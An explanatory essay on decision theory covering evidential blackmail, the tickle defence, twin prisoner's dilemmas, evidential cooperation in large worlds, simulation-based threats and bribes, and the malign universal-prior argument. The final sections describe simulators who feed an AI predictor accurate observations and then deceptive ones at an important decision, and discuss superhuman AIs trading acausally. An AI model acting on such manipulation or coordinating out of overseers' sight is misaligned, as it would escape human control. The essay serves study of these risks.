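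Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem also object to how the comparison groups are chosen. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) present the two-boxers' argument that causal agents do better both among people who walk into a room with a full box and among those who walk into a room with an empty one. Evidentialists reject that comparison, and can do so consistently, because the homeowner knows that she has the letter, whereas Newcomb's agent does not know whether the box is full. An evidentialist who always compares people with the same evidence will take one box and pay what the letter demands. The question is whether that is the right comparison when somebody else has decided who gets the evidence.

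The predictor need not be perfect, but with the original figures she must come close. Suppose she is right about the agent's reply 99% of the time, whether or not there is a scandal. Because scandals are so rare, most of the letters that refusers receive result from her mistakes. The chance of a scandal given a letter and a refusal is only about 28%, for an expected loss of $43 million, so even an evidential agent refuses. Such an agent pays only if the predictor's accuracy is above roughly 99.8%. The termite letter works with a much less accurate predictor because the demand is only a thousandth of the damage. With the same 0.4% prior chance of termites and a 99% accurate predictor, the expected loss given a refusal is about $284,000, so an evidential agent pays the $1,000. Soares thinks that 51% accuracy could be enough if the gap between damage and demand were large enough.

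### Managing the news

In 1981 David Lewis, with Newcomb's problem in mind, complained that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein consider Newcomb's problem a poor test, because philosophers disagree about the right answer and some theories recommend one-boxing without regard to its value as news.

It is also harder to say what is wrong with managing the news than Lewis's phrase suggests. Joe Carlsmith points out in *Can you control the past?* that there is nothing irrational about working harder to manage the news of one's promotion. Managing the news is difficult when one can't influence the event. Someone who is 70% sure that her candidate lost yesterday's election gains nothing by leaving the newspaper unread, since she will still be 70% sure. Arif Ahmed would call a theory ostrich-like only if it recommended tampering directly with one's beliefs,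 for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem fantastic, and EDT does not recommend that. The homeowner who pays isn't deceiving herself, since the letter makes her right to become confident that she has no termites, but critics say she is wrong to pay for that confidence.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) uses the letter to argue that EDT treats spurious correlations as relevant to the decision, while CDT treats some relevant ones as spurious. Across all homeowners, those who would pay and those who would refuse have termites equally often. Paying is correlated with a sound house only among those who receive the letter, because the sender selects them to produce that correlation. EDT recommends paying because of this correlation, even though paying has no effect on the termites. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the forecast does track the choice, and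 CDT ignores this.

A CDT agent refuses to pay, but Yudkowsky and Soares see the same fault in her reasoning as in Newcomb's problem. If she has termites, she thinks she would still have received the letter had she paid, although an infallible predictor would not have sent it in that case. An FDT agent also refuses, but she reasons that whether the letter is sent depends on her reply, while whether she has termites does not.

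Carlsmith describes a variant in which CDT does badly. Once a year the predictor writes to every homeowner asking for $1,000. She leaves the house alone if she has predicted payment, and puts termites in it if she has predicted refusal. She keeps writing however people respond, so refusing does not deter her. A causal agent ignores the letters and gets termites every year, while an evidential agent pays and never gets them. In both versions the letter arrives too late for the response to affect the termites, yet Carlsmith finds paying more reasonable in this variant. He therefore suspects that the problem with paying in the original is more that it leads to more letters than that it tries to control the past.

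An evidential agent can sustain a misleading correlation by acting on it. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, she chooses between taking $1 and taking $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit her brain and reverse her choice, in which case she will need a $1,000 check-up. If she expects to take the $1, then taking the $100 would be evidence that a ray had hit her and that she faced a net loss of $900. So she takes the $1, which confirms her expectation. If someone told a causal agent that she takes the $100 only when a ray hits her, she would take it anyway, making the claim false.

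### The tickle defence and ratification

Evidentialists can often answer such cases with the tickle defence, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed as a reply to the smoking case. Carlsmith repeats an example of Ahmed's, in which a woman wakes up with all her clocks broken and wonders whether to run to work. People who run to work tend to be late already, but many of them run because they know they are late. She would run because she doesn't know the time. Once she takes her own reasons into account, running is no further evidence that she is late, so EDT lets her run.

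Ahmed acknowledges that the tickle defence assumes people are aware of everything that influences their decisions. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) considers a version of the smoking case in which everyone wants to smoke, and smokers and abstainers differ only in the decision rule they follow. In this case no informative tickle comes before the decision, so deciding to smoke is itself the bad news. We also can't assume that rational people all follow the same rule, since some make mistakes about decision theory for decades despite careful thought. Ahmed himself has argued that a common cause of this kind can defeat the tickle defence in prisoner's dilemmas.

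Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless recommend that philosophers stop using the smoking case. If everybody followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and there would be no correlation for an evidential agent to worry about. They prefer the letter because they think the tickle defence cannot help with it. Even a homeowner who knows all her own beliefs and desires will pay, since with an infallible predictor, refusing still implies that she has termites.

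Another repair is the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's ratification, which allows an agent to choose only an act that still looks best assuming she has decided on it. If the homeowner has decided to pay and considers changing her mind at the last moment, refusing would still be evidence of termites, so paying passes the test. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the only way to stop her from paying is to make her so certain she will refuse that she gives paying probability zero and cannot evaluate it. They cite James Joyce's objection that EDT can hardly be the correct theory if somebody else has to identify the best act and then convince the agent that she will choose it.

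These arguments require the predictor to be right about the act itself, including any last-minute change of mind. If the predictor relies on the homeowner's settled inclination, and the homeowner can perceive it too, both defences work again. A homeowner who finds herself inclined to refuse can infer from the letter that she has termites, and paying on impulse would not be evidence against that. If she finds herself inclined to pay, she can infer that she has none and keep her $1,000. EDT therefore recommends refusing in both cases. But by the same reasoning, EDT would recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because her inclination would already tell her what was in box B. Carlsmith notes this tension between making the tickle defence always work and keeping EDT distinct from CDT. He is interested in EDT largely because it recommends taking one box, and he considers the letter a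 solid counterexample to EDT.

A further defence applies if the predictor works by simulating the homeowner. Treutlein (2017) argues in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail* that the homeowner then cannot know whether she is real or simulated. This uncertainty moves her reasoning closer to what she would have chosen before learning her situation.

### A case without an outside predictor

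Isaacs and Levinstein agree that the letter counts against EDT, but they think a case they call Torture counts against it more strongly, since it involves no exotic predictor. Kidnappers toss a fair coin without showing it to their captive, John. They will eventually free him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. First he goes through two rounds in a cell, and a light flashes in each. After heads, the light is green with 90% probability and red with 10%. After tails, the probabilities are reversed. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that it flashes red in any later round. His captors then erase his memory. He is certain that he always makes the same choice on seeing red. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which round he is in.

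Paying cannot affect the coin, so under CDT he should keep his dollar. Under EDT he should pay. If he doesn't pay, the red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he does, he may be in the second round looking at a light he rigged in the first, which would carry no information of its own. Or he may have seen an honest green light in the first round, in which case the two lights cancel out and the chance of torture is 50%. His overall estimate must therefore fall between 50% and 90%.

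To see where the improvement comes from, imagine 200 such kidnappings, half of them after heads and half after tails:

| | Red flashes when torture awaits | Red flashes when release awaits | Share that precede torture |
|---|---|---|---|
| John never pays | 180 | 20 | 90% |
| John always pays | 189 | 29 | 86.7% |

The kidnappers torture John 100 times in both rows. Paying only adds red flashes, which makes each one slightly less alarming. If John counts every flash equally and would rather lose $61 than be tortured, EDT recommends paying up to $2 for this 3.3-point improvement.

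Isaacs and Levinstein compare John to a migraine sufferer whose forecasting company offers, for a fee, to add false alarms. Even EDT would not recommend buying them in advance, but once an alarm has come, the sufferer would be glad to learn that he had bought them, since the alarm might then be false. John pays now because paying is evidence that he paid earlier. Payers also face torture as often as non-payers and end up poorer, so the argument from winnings that favours EDT in Newcomb's problem counts against it here.

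Isaacs and Levinstein argue that the tickle defence does not help, because the relevant correlation is between John's actual choices in the two rounds, and no prior feeling can screen off that correlation. They concede that a ratification requirement would probably change EDT's advice, but they are sceptical of such requirements, partly because these sometimes forbid every available act.

The argument also depends on how John should reason about his own position in time. According to the Relevance Limiting Thesis, information about one's own place in the world should not affect one's opinion about what the world is like. On this thesis, John learns from the red light only that he sees red at least once. Rigging the device after one red flash cannot change whether that is true, so he puts the chance of torture at about 84% whether he pays or not, and EDT no longer recommends paying. Isaacs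 and Levinstein say that most specialists reject the thesis. Suppose the device replaced each green flash with two greens and a red, and each red flash with a green and two reds. John would be certain to see both colours, so on this thesis he would learn nothing about the coin from the flashes.

A related dispute, the Sleeping Beauty problem, remains open. Experimenters wake a woman once or twice depending on a coin toss, erase her memory in between, and ask how likely she thinks heads is. "Halfers" answer one half, and others answer one third. The philosopher Rachael Briggs argued that a halfer who follows CDT will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the halfer answer and concludes that CDT is the wrong theory for the problem.

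Conitzer's *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) constructs a Dutch book against evidential agents. Beauty wakes in a white room and is two-thirds confident that she also wakes in a black room on the other day, where she gets the same offer. The bet costs 24 and pays 33 if she does wake in a black room on the other day. An evidential agent takes accepting now as evidence that she accepts on both days, so she expects to gain 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4. A causal agent counts only the current bet, expects 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2, and declines.

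Isaacs and Levinstein avoid most of this dispute by adding a second fair coin to John's case, which determines whether the first light is bright and the second dim, or the reverse. John then never has the same experience twice, so even on the Relevance Limiting Thesis, seeing a dim red light rules out every possibility in which no dim red light appears. The main theories of self-locating belief disagree about cases where the number of experiences varies, but John has two however the coins land. On all of those theories, the chance of torture is about 86.7% if he pays and 90% if he does not, and under EDT he should pay.

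## Trade between agents who never interact

A blackmailer uses a forecast of the target's answer to take her money. Two agents who can foresee each other's choices might instead use that knowledge to help each other, even if they can never communicate. The simplest case is a prisoner's dilemma between twins who think so alike that they nearly always choose the same way. Each sits in a separate room and must cooperate or defect.

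| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A causal agent starts with some probability p that her twin will cooperate. Because her choice has no effect on the twin, she uses the same p for both options:

Cooperating: 2p

Defecting: 3p + 1 × (1 − p) = 2p + 1

Defecting is worth exactly 1 more than cooperating, whatever p is. So she defects, her twin does the same, and each gets 1 when both could have had 2. Knowing that her twin will match her only makes her sure that both will defect.

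An evidential agent lets the probability vary with her choice. Suppose she thinks the twin will match her with probability m, whichever option she takes:

Cooperating: 2m

Defecting: 1 × m + 3 × (1 − m) = 3 − 2m

She cooperates if m is above 75%. At 80%, cooperating is worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes worked out these two figures and cooperated, and sometimes argued from dominance and defected.

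Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses the output of her decision procedure everywhere it runs. An exact twin runs the same procedure, so the agent compares a world in which both cooperate with one in which both defect, and she cooperates.

### Two Newcomb problems side by side

Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the two puzzles are the same. In his version of the Prisoners' Dilemma, each prisoner may take the $1,000 in front of him, and he receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other prisoner leaves her $1,000. In Newcomb's problem, the agent receives the million if and only if a predictor forecasts that she will leave her thousand.

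Lewis removes the remaining differences one at a time. The forecast need not come before the choice, as long as the choice cannot affect it. Nobody has to make a forecast at all, provided the million depends on some process that could have been the basis for one. The ideal process would be to put a replica of the agent in a replica of her situation and see what it does. The easiest replica to find is another person facing the same choice.

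According to Lewis, even a poor replica is enough to make the two conceptions of rationality disagree. They do so once the average chance of a match is above (1 + r)/2, where r is the smaller prize divided by the larger one. With his prizes the threshold is 50.05%, as in Newcomb's problem. In the twins' dilemma, an agent who cooperates gives up 1 and the other player gains 2, so r is one half and the threshold is 75%.

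Lewis would take the thousand no matter how alike the prisoners were. He also used the comparison to answer people who dismissed Newcomb's problem as too far-fetched to matter, arguing that prisoner's dilemmas are common in real life. *When to take one box, when to take two* also treats the dilemma as Newcomb-like, with two embezzlers as the players. It warns readers not to let the moral overtones of "cooperate" and "defect" affect their view of what is rational.

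### Superrationality

In 1983, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter reached the opposite conclusion from Lewis, through reasoning he called superrationality. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, describes a simplified version of a game that Hofstadter played with friends and colleagues. Twenty people receive the same letter. Each can reply C to give every other player $2, or D to give herself $5. If everyone replies C, each gets $38, and if everyone replies D, each gets $5. A player does $5 better by replying D, whatever the others do. But the letter tells the players that they think in similar ways about problems like this one.

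Hofstadter compared the players to schoolchildren doing the same division problem. The children work out the answer rather than choosing it, and they all get the same one if they reason properly. Similarly, if reasoning leads one player to C, it should lead the others there too. He denied that this involved telepathy or any strange form of causation.

With 20 players, even a loose similarity between them can be enough for an evidential agent to reply C. Replying C loses her $5, and each additional C from another player gains her $2. She replies C if doing so raises the number of other Cs she expects by more than 2.5, which is an increase of about 13 percentage points in the probability that each of the other 19 players replies C.

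But information about the others can undermine the argument. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who is very good at predicting replies. As the agent hands over her card, he tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will choose D. Her own choice now gives her almost no further evidence about theirs, so an evidential agent changes her reply to D. If he says much the same to everybody, they all reason this way and choose D, so his prediction comes true. An evidential agent pays a perfect blackmailer for a similar reason. Players who had committed in advance to ignoring the postal worker would do better, and updateless decision theory (UDT) builds on this idea.

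### Exchange between agents with different goals

Acausal trade extends this reasoning to agents who want different things. In an example from Oesterheld, two agents in different worlds can each do much more for the other's goals than for their own. One cares only about reducing suffering, but little is left in her world. She can reduce it slightly further, for a gain of 1, or set up a happy society that makes art and does science, which would be worth 100 to agents elsewhere who value those things. The other agent values art, but her world already has plenty, and she could relieve a great deal of suffering there with few resources.

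The first agent will never observe the second, so to trade, she has to infer that someone like the second probably exists. She must estimate what this partner wants, perhaps from what evolved creatures tend to want. Then she has to find an exchange that both would accept, without being able to negotiate. She makes her contribution because she thinks the partner's depends on it. The partner must also care about what happens in places she will never visit, because someone who cares only about her own experiences gains nothing from such a trade.

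Suppose each agent can give up 1 unit to produce 3 for the other, so that both gain 2 if both give. Let g be the probability that the partner gives if the agent gives, and k the probability that the partner gives if the agent keeps her unit. An evidential agent calculates:

Giving: 3g − 1

Keeping: 3k

She gives if g − k is more than one third. What matters is how far the partner's giving depends on hers, and a generous partner is no reason to give:

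| Chance partner gives if agent gives | Chance partner gives if agent keeps | Value of giving | Value of keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 1.7 | 2.55 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 40% | 0% | 0.2 | 0 |

The evidential agent keeps her unit in the first case, although the partner will almost certainly give, and gives it in the last case, although the partner probably won't. Trade is harder when she doubts that the partner exists. If she is 50% sure that it does, her giving has to make an existing partner more likely to give by over 67 percentage points.

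A causal agent assigns the same probability to her partner giving whether she gives or keeps, because her choice has no effect on the partner. For her, giving is always worth 1 less than keeping, so she never gives.

### Why one agent's giving would depend on another's

If agents reason alike, an agent who thinks the problem through and decides to give has evidence that the others will give too. The agents do not have to examine one another. But this is evidence only about agents who share her reasons. Oesterheld points out that it would be fruitless to cooperate on these grounds with 19 people known to laugh at superrationality.

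An agent can also simulate the partner, and give only if the simulated partner gives. This lets quite different agents strike a conditional bargain, but it requires a detailed model of the partner. It can also lead to an endless regress if each simulation contains a simulation of the other agent. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) thinks that humans might be able to cooperate through shared reasoning, but that trade through mutual simulation is probably feasible only for superhuman AI systems.

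The agents can avoid the regress if each proves something about how the other will behave instead of simulating it. *Acausal normalcy* says such proofs take much less computation than nested simulations. *Math for AI safety* (2026) reports that two programs able to read each other's source code can provably cooperate even if they are not copies, a result that researchers have now checked by machine. Distant agents cannot exchange source code, though, so each would first have to work out what kind of program the other is.

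*Evidential cooperation in large worlds potential objections* (Nguyen and Aldred, 2024) reserves the term "acausal trade" for conditional bargains and treats cooperation through similarity as separate. Treutlein sees no principled distinction between the two. An agent who asks what a similar but not identical agent would do must consider that the other is asking the same about her, so she cannot settle her beliefs about the partner before she chooses. A commenter on Nguyen and Aldred's piece made much the same point and added that an agent who starts to cooperate because of a similarity may stop being similar by doing so.

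The kind of dependence also matters to FDT, which counts only subjunctive dependence, the link between systems that compute or model the same function. An agent and its exact twin clearly have this link. Nguyen and Aldred cite Sylvester Kollin's argument that FDT might not support the much broader cooperation its proponents want it to.

### Cooperation across a large universe

Oesterheld thinks superrationality seldom matters much on Earth, because people usually have better evidence about what others will do than their own choices provide. But physics suggests that the universe is vast or even infinite, and some of its inhabitants probably think about such problems the way we do. If we and they care about what happens in each other's parts of the universe, everyone could gain by giving some weight to everyone else's goals. Oesterheld called this multiverse-wide superrationality, using "multiverse"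 for any universe large enough to contain many such agents. Later writers mostly call it evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL.

His simplest calculation assumes n agents who all make the same choice. Each can produce some amount of value for her own goals, or a different amount for each of k others picked at random. If they all help others, any one agent has a k/n chance of benefiting from each of the n choices, so she benefits k times on average. She should therefore give her own goals no priority and help others whenever k times the benefit to each is more than she could have produced for herself.

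An agent can trade this way even if those she helps cannot help her. Oesterheld imagines a long line of players who don't know their places in it. Each can keep $2 or give $5 to the next player, who has no way to repay her. If a player gives, the player before her probably gives too, so she can expect about $5 instead of $2. Players who know their places may fail to cooperate, because the first has nobody before her and keeps the $2, the second foresees this and does the same, and so on down the line.

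### Choosing the compromise

When agents have different resources and goals, it is no longer obvious what cooperation would involve. In an example from Treutlein's model, Alice has 10 units of resources, Bob has 5, and each cares about what happens in both places. Alice gains 1 from each unit that either of them spends on her goals. Bob gains √(2x) from x units spent on his goals in either place, so the first units spent in each place help him most. If both spend everything on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.2. If Alice instead spends 1 unit on Bob's goals and Bob spends 2 on hers, she gets 11 and he gets about 3.9.

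Many other deals would also leave both better off. A deal is efficient if no change to it would help one party without hurting the other. In the efficient deals, Alice and Bob each spend the same amount on Bob's goals, because an extra unit then does him equal good in either place. Both gain if that amount is between 1.25 and 2.5 units. Alice prefers the low end of that range and Bob the high end. They cannot negotiate, so each must guess where the other will settle.

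Treutlein suggests that Alice and Bob could both use the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. Each would then spend about 1.85 units on Bob's goals, leaving Alice with 11.3 and Bob with 3.8. This solution follows from a few plausible axioms, so agents who have never met might converge on it for the same reasons. That would make it a Schelling point, an option that people can coordinate on without communicating because it stands out.

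Oesterheld proposes that everyone maximise a shared utility function, a weighted sum of all the participants' utilities, with weights that give each the same expected gain. Treutlein proves that an efficient outcome requires everyone to maximise the same weighted sum, but argues against choosing the weights by putting their utility functions on a common scale, because this can leave some participants worse off than with no deal. Oesterheld makes a similar point with the example of a compromise that gives equal weight to the preferences of a millionaire and a beggar. The millionaire spends half her resources on the beggar's wishes and gets little back.

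Treutlein's solution leaves two difficulties. It measures gains against what each agent would have done without a deal, but that is unclear when there is no actual negotiation that could break down. In larger groups, some members can also sometimes do better by making a separate deal among themselves, and an agent must then guess which group to join as well as which terms to accept.

### Whether the dependence is strong enough

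Most agents elsewhere will be far from copies of the deliberating agent, so her choice may be only very weak evidence about theirs. Oesterheld replies that a large number of agents can compensate for weak evidence about each one. If cooperating gives her reason to think each of a billion agents is 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, she can expect ten million more of them to cooperate.

An agent who has only a small chance of influencing each of many others can still be almost certain to influence many of them. Similarly, if each ball in a box of a million has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains many blue balls. Nguyen and Aldred acknowledge that the comparison fails if the agent probably influences nobody and has only a small chance of influencing everyone at once.

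Some agents might tend to do the opposite of what a given agent does, but three or more agents cannot all be perfect opposites of one another. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same thing.

Having many agents helps because an agent's goals can be served anywhere. For example, reducing suffering on a distant planet serves the goals of everyone who wants less suffering. But when an agent spends resources on others' goals, she also gets evidence that agents who share her goals are doing the same, which leaves fewer resources for those goals. Treutlein's condition for gains from trade weighs this loss against the gain from other agents serving her goals.

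Suppose again that each gift uses 1 unit and produces 3. Her giving is evidence of ten million additional gifts from agents with different goals, all of which benefit her goals, for a gain of 30 million. If it is also evidence of ten million additional gifts from agents who share her goals, she loses 10 million and still gains 20 million overall. If it is instead evidence of 50 million such gifts, she should keep her unit. With numbers this large, the overall strength of the dependence hardly matters, and she should give only if more than a quarter of the additional gifts come from agents whose goals differ from hers.

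Critics doubt that the share is high enough. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that agents' choices are plausibly much more correlated with those of agents who share their values. Jim Buhler, in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, explains why this might be so. For their choices to be correlated, two agents who follow the same decision theory must also process evidence in similar ways and have seen compatible evidence. Even one person on two different days might not meet these conditions, if her mood had changed or she heard the argument from somebody else. Another agent who does meet them probably has a similar origin to hers, and therefore similar values.

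Another of Treutlein's examples shows how much this could cost. It has two kinds of agent, and each agent divides her resources between her own kind's goals and the other's. The value of spending on a goal grows with the square root of the amount. If p is the share of other agents who are of the other kind, and everyone spends a share s of her resources on the other kind's goals, then an agent's expected value is proportional to:

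(1 − p) × √(1 − s) + p × √s

The first term comes from agents of her own kind and the second from the others. Treutlein argues that doubts about who is similar enough to cooperate can be included in p, so it can also stand for the share of the agents linked to her who have different goals. Choosing the best s for each p gives:

| Linked agents with different goals (p) | Resources each spends on the other's goals (s) | Gain over no trade |
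|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

As p falls, the gain shrinks roughly in proportion to p squared, because fewer agents might help her and each gives less when facing the same odds. If returns to spending diminish faster, as with a logarithm, the gain shrinks more slowly.

Oesterheld answers the critics by arguing that a decision theory specifies how agents should pursue their goals, not which goals they should have. An evidential agent could want almost anything, so some agents with different goals probably reason alike, but they may be only a small share of the agents who reason that way. A better reply is that some exchanges benefit the recipient far more than they burden the giver. If the giver gives up 1 unit of value and the recipient gains 100, as in the example of suffering and art, trade is worthwhile when about 1% of the additional gifts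 come from agents with different goals. Trade could then be worthwhile even if agents who reason alike strongly tend to share values, but only if such exchanges exist and the agents can recognise them.

### Finding partners and knowing what they want

An agent cannot list her partners, and her guesses about their values may be poor. Buhler thinks a person who acts on such guesses is more likely to waste her effort than to gain from trade.

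The usual reply is that she does not need to identify anyone. *Acausal normalcy* recommends thinking about the norms that a whole society of civilisations might converge on, rather than fixating on one partner. Nguyen and Aldred recommend helping in ways that suit a broad range of values and leaving the details to better-informed successors. They are also optimistic that agents in very different circumstances could make the same abstract commitment to do their best from now on for the combined values of everyone they are cooperating with. A commenter was unconvinced that so many agents would find this commitment so natural. Nguyen and Aldred also know of unpublished work arguing that differences between agents' options make ECL irrelevant in practice.

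Possible partners will also want opposite things. For every agent who would reward some act, there might be another who would reward its opposite. Pascal's argument for betting on one god faces a similar objection, since other gods might punish the bet. Oesterheld accepts that evenly matched demands cancel out. He compares them to charities for and against gun control, which could both do more good by giving the same amount to a cause they agree on. Cooperating agents would likewise ignore the disputed question and spend their resources on goals that many of them share. This answers the objection only where such goals exist and the agent can guess them accurately. Buhler quotes Joe Carlsmith's suspicion that present efforts of this kind will look misguided in hindsight, even if the decision theory behind them is right.

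The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group, did some of the work on this subject. According to CLR's *Overview*, evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is not currently one of its research priorities.

### Receiving without giving

Each agent would do best if everyone else cooperated and she did not. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who hopes that the rational policy is to cooperate unless one's name is Dennis. But every other player has the same selfish reason to exempt herself, so if Dennis adopts his policy, Dana will probably adopt the policy of cooperating unless one's name is Dana. Pretending to cooperate doesn't help either, because nobody is watching and one agent's pretence is evidence that others are pretending too.

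This reply works only if the dependence extends to the final decision. If the partner resembles the agent in her early deliberations but not in her last-minute temptations, an evidential agent will give in to temptation, because giving in is no longer evidence about the partner. A partner who can simulate the agent, or prove what she will do, may also foresee the temptation. Agents whose choices do not depend on hers may still benefit from what she does. She can exclude the ones she recognises, and the rest do not make giving a mistake as long as enough other agents respond.

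### The causal theorist's view

Causal theorists can accept the evidential calculations and still refuse to give. Lewis says of his prisoner that "he would be ratted on or not regardless of whether he ratted." Similarly, a distant partner's 3 units will arrive or not regardless of what the agent does, and she is 1 better off in either case if she keeps her own unit. On this view she forgoes no gain by keeping it, because nothing she could do would cause her partner to give. Two evidential agents may gain 2 each while two causal agents gain nothing, but either evidential agent would have gained 3 if she had kept her unit. Evidentialists answer that if the agents think alike, the outcome they should least expect is that one keeps her unit while the other gives.

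Precommitment does little to reconcile the two sides here. A causal agent has reason to commit to cooperating with future copies of herself, but agents in distant galaxies do not descend from her, so her commitments cannot affect them. Oesterheld makes a partial exception for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which the world keeps splitting into branches. An agent who commits before a split affects her successors in every later branch.

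William MacAskill and colleagues argue that even someone who thinks EDT is probably wrong should usually follow it in such cases. If EDT is right, the choices of every agent linked to hers count too, so far more is at stake than if CDT is right. Nguyen and Aldred think people should take EDT seriously enough not to need this argument. They share the discomfort that someone nearly certain of CDT would feel at giving up resources because of a theory she considers absurd.

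## Threats and bribes through the possibility of being simulated

In acausal trade, a causal agent keeps her unit because nothing she does can cause a distant partner to reward her. The partner can change this by running detailed simulations of her and rewarding the simulated copies. A copy remembers and sees the same things as the original, so the agent can't tell whether she is the original or a copy. If she is a copy, the partner will see what she does and reward her for it, so her action causes the reward.

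### Why a causal agent complies

Suppose the distant agent wants her to do something that costs her 10 units, and pays 100 units to each simulated copy that does it. Let s be the probability that she is simulated, which she sets equal to the simulated share of all her copies, counting the original as one. With a cost C and a reward R, her expected values are:

Complying: s × R − C

Refusing: 0

She complies if s is above C/R, which is 10% here.

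| Share of copies that are simulated (s) | Value of complying |
|---|---|
| 5% | −5 |
| 10% | 0 |
| 50% | 40 |
| 99.9% | 89.9 |

She uses the same s for both acts, as CDT requires. The distant agent could also threaten to take 100 units from every copy that refuses, and the threshold would again be 10%. Roko's basilisk, an online thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who did not help create it, is often presented as such a threat.

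A commenter on Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) used a similar case, with s at 99.9%, to argue against the common belief that causal agents stay out of acausal trade. The commenter argued that distant agents can influence causal agents even if causal agents don't try to influence them. Wyeth replied that believing one may be simulated is different from trading, because a causal agent serves only whoever controls the universe she thinks she is in. He also noted that threats may stay credible for longer than promises. An agent who complies learns whether the reward arrives, but never learns what would have happened if she had refused.

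The value of s depends on which side the agent takes in the Sleeping Beauty dispute. Suppose she thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody is running a million copies of her, and that otherwise she is the only one. If she reasons like a thirder, she expects 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 simulated copies for each original, so s is 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%. If she reasons like a halfer, she doesn't treat the number of copies as evidence that the simulator exists, so s is just under 0.1% and she refuses.

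The distant agent also needs a motive to run the copies, since doing so uses resources and she benefits only if the original complies. The original never observes the simulations and only infers that somebody is probably running them. In Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, which credits an earlier version of the idea to Rolf Nelson, Yudkowsky points out that any harm comes from the original's own model of the distant agent. A distant agent who reasoned causally would therefore not run the copies, since running them would not change what the original believes. She has a reason to run them only if she thinks her decision is linked to the original's model of it. She would prefer the original to expect copies that she never makes, but if the original's model is good enough to detect this, she has to make them. So a causal agent can be the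 target of such a scheme, but only an agent who rejects CDT has a reason to carry it out.

### The universal prior

Critics think that an agent like AIXI, the dualistic learner from the first section, is exposed in a further way, because of how it weighs hypotheses. AIXI uses the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior after its inventor, Ray Solomonoff. Its hypotheses are all the programs that some fixed general-purpose computer can run. A program n bits long gets a weight of 2^−n, so each extra bit halves the weight. The prior weight of a sequence of observations x is the total weight of the programs that would print it:

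M(x) = Σ 2^−length(p), summed over every program p whose output begins with x

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) explains that to predict the next bit after 0101 with the Solomonoff prior, one compares the weight of 01010 with the weight of 01011. Running time does not affect a program's weight, so a short program that computes an entire universe from its beginning can outweigh a slightly longer one that finishes immediately.

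A physical theory describes things like particles and fields, but AIXI's hypotheses have to print what its own sensors record. A program that computes the right physics must also specify where in the universe AIXI's camera is and how to convert the matter there into pixels. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, discusses these "bridge rules" with Daniel Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). She says that they make the whole hypothesis much more complex than the physics alone. Wei Dai, who discussed the problem with Wyeth, divides the length of such a program into three parts:

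Length = laws of physics + starting conditions + pointer to the observer

Now suppose that a civilisation in some other universe simulates ours, works out what the camera will record, and writes the result in a place that is easy to specify. Kosoy suggests their equivalent of electron spins. A program that computes their universe and reads off that place will print the same observations. The following figures are invented:

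| | Ordinary universe | Simulators' universe |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions | 400 bits | 450 bits |
| Pointer to the observations | 300 bits | 200 bits |
| Total | 700 bits | 650 bits |

The simulators' universe takes more bits to describe, but its program is 50 bits shorter overall, so it gets 2^50 times the weight, or odds of about a quadrillion to one. An AIXI that compared only these two programs would be practically certain that it was in a simulation. Kosoy's own example uses a saving of 100 bits, which gives odds of 2^100 to one.

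The simulators could deliberately make the pointer shorter. They can look for places that are easy to specify and write to many of them, whereas the people who built the camera did not know or care how many bits it would take to locate it from the laws of physics. The simulators can also choose whose observations to copy. On the ordinary hypothesis, the program must use bits to specify the arbitrary fact that the data come from this camera and not from some dust cloud. Simulators who copy only agents with important decisions to make have already narrowed the search. Writers on the subject call this advantage the anthropic update. Xu guesses that simulators might care about only one in a million to one in a billion of the universes that use such a prior, and about one decision in a thousand within them. Together these would give an advantage of about 30 to 40 bits.

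### The malign-prior argument

The computer scientist Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that the universal prior is malign. Some short programs compute universes in which intelligent life evolves and survives for a very long time. The inhabitants may discover that their physics is simple, and realise that anyone who uses the universal prior must then give their universe substantial weight. If they want to affect what happens elsewhere, they can look for users of the prior who are about to make important decisions, and write out those users' observations in places that are easy to locate. They copy the observations accurately until the decision arrives, then write whatever prediction will lead the user to act as they wish.

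Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly for a million bits and then makes false predictions need not be longer than one that goes on predicting correctly, because it specifies only the physics of the simulators' universe. The inhabitants themselves come up with the plan to be accurate first and deceptive later. He estimates that such a universe, based on a simple grid of cells called the Game of Life, might take only 10 to 1,000 bytes to specify, while the observations that precede an important decision might run to a million bytes.

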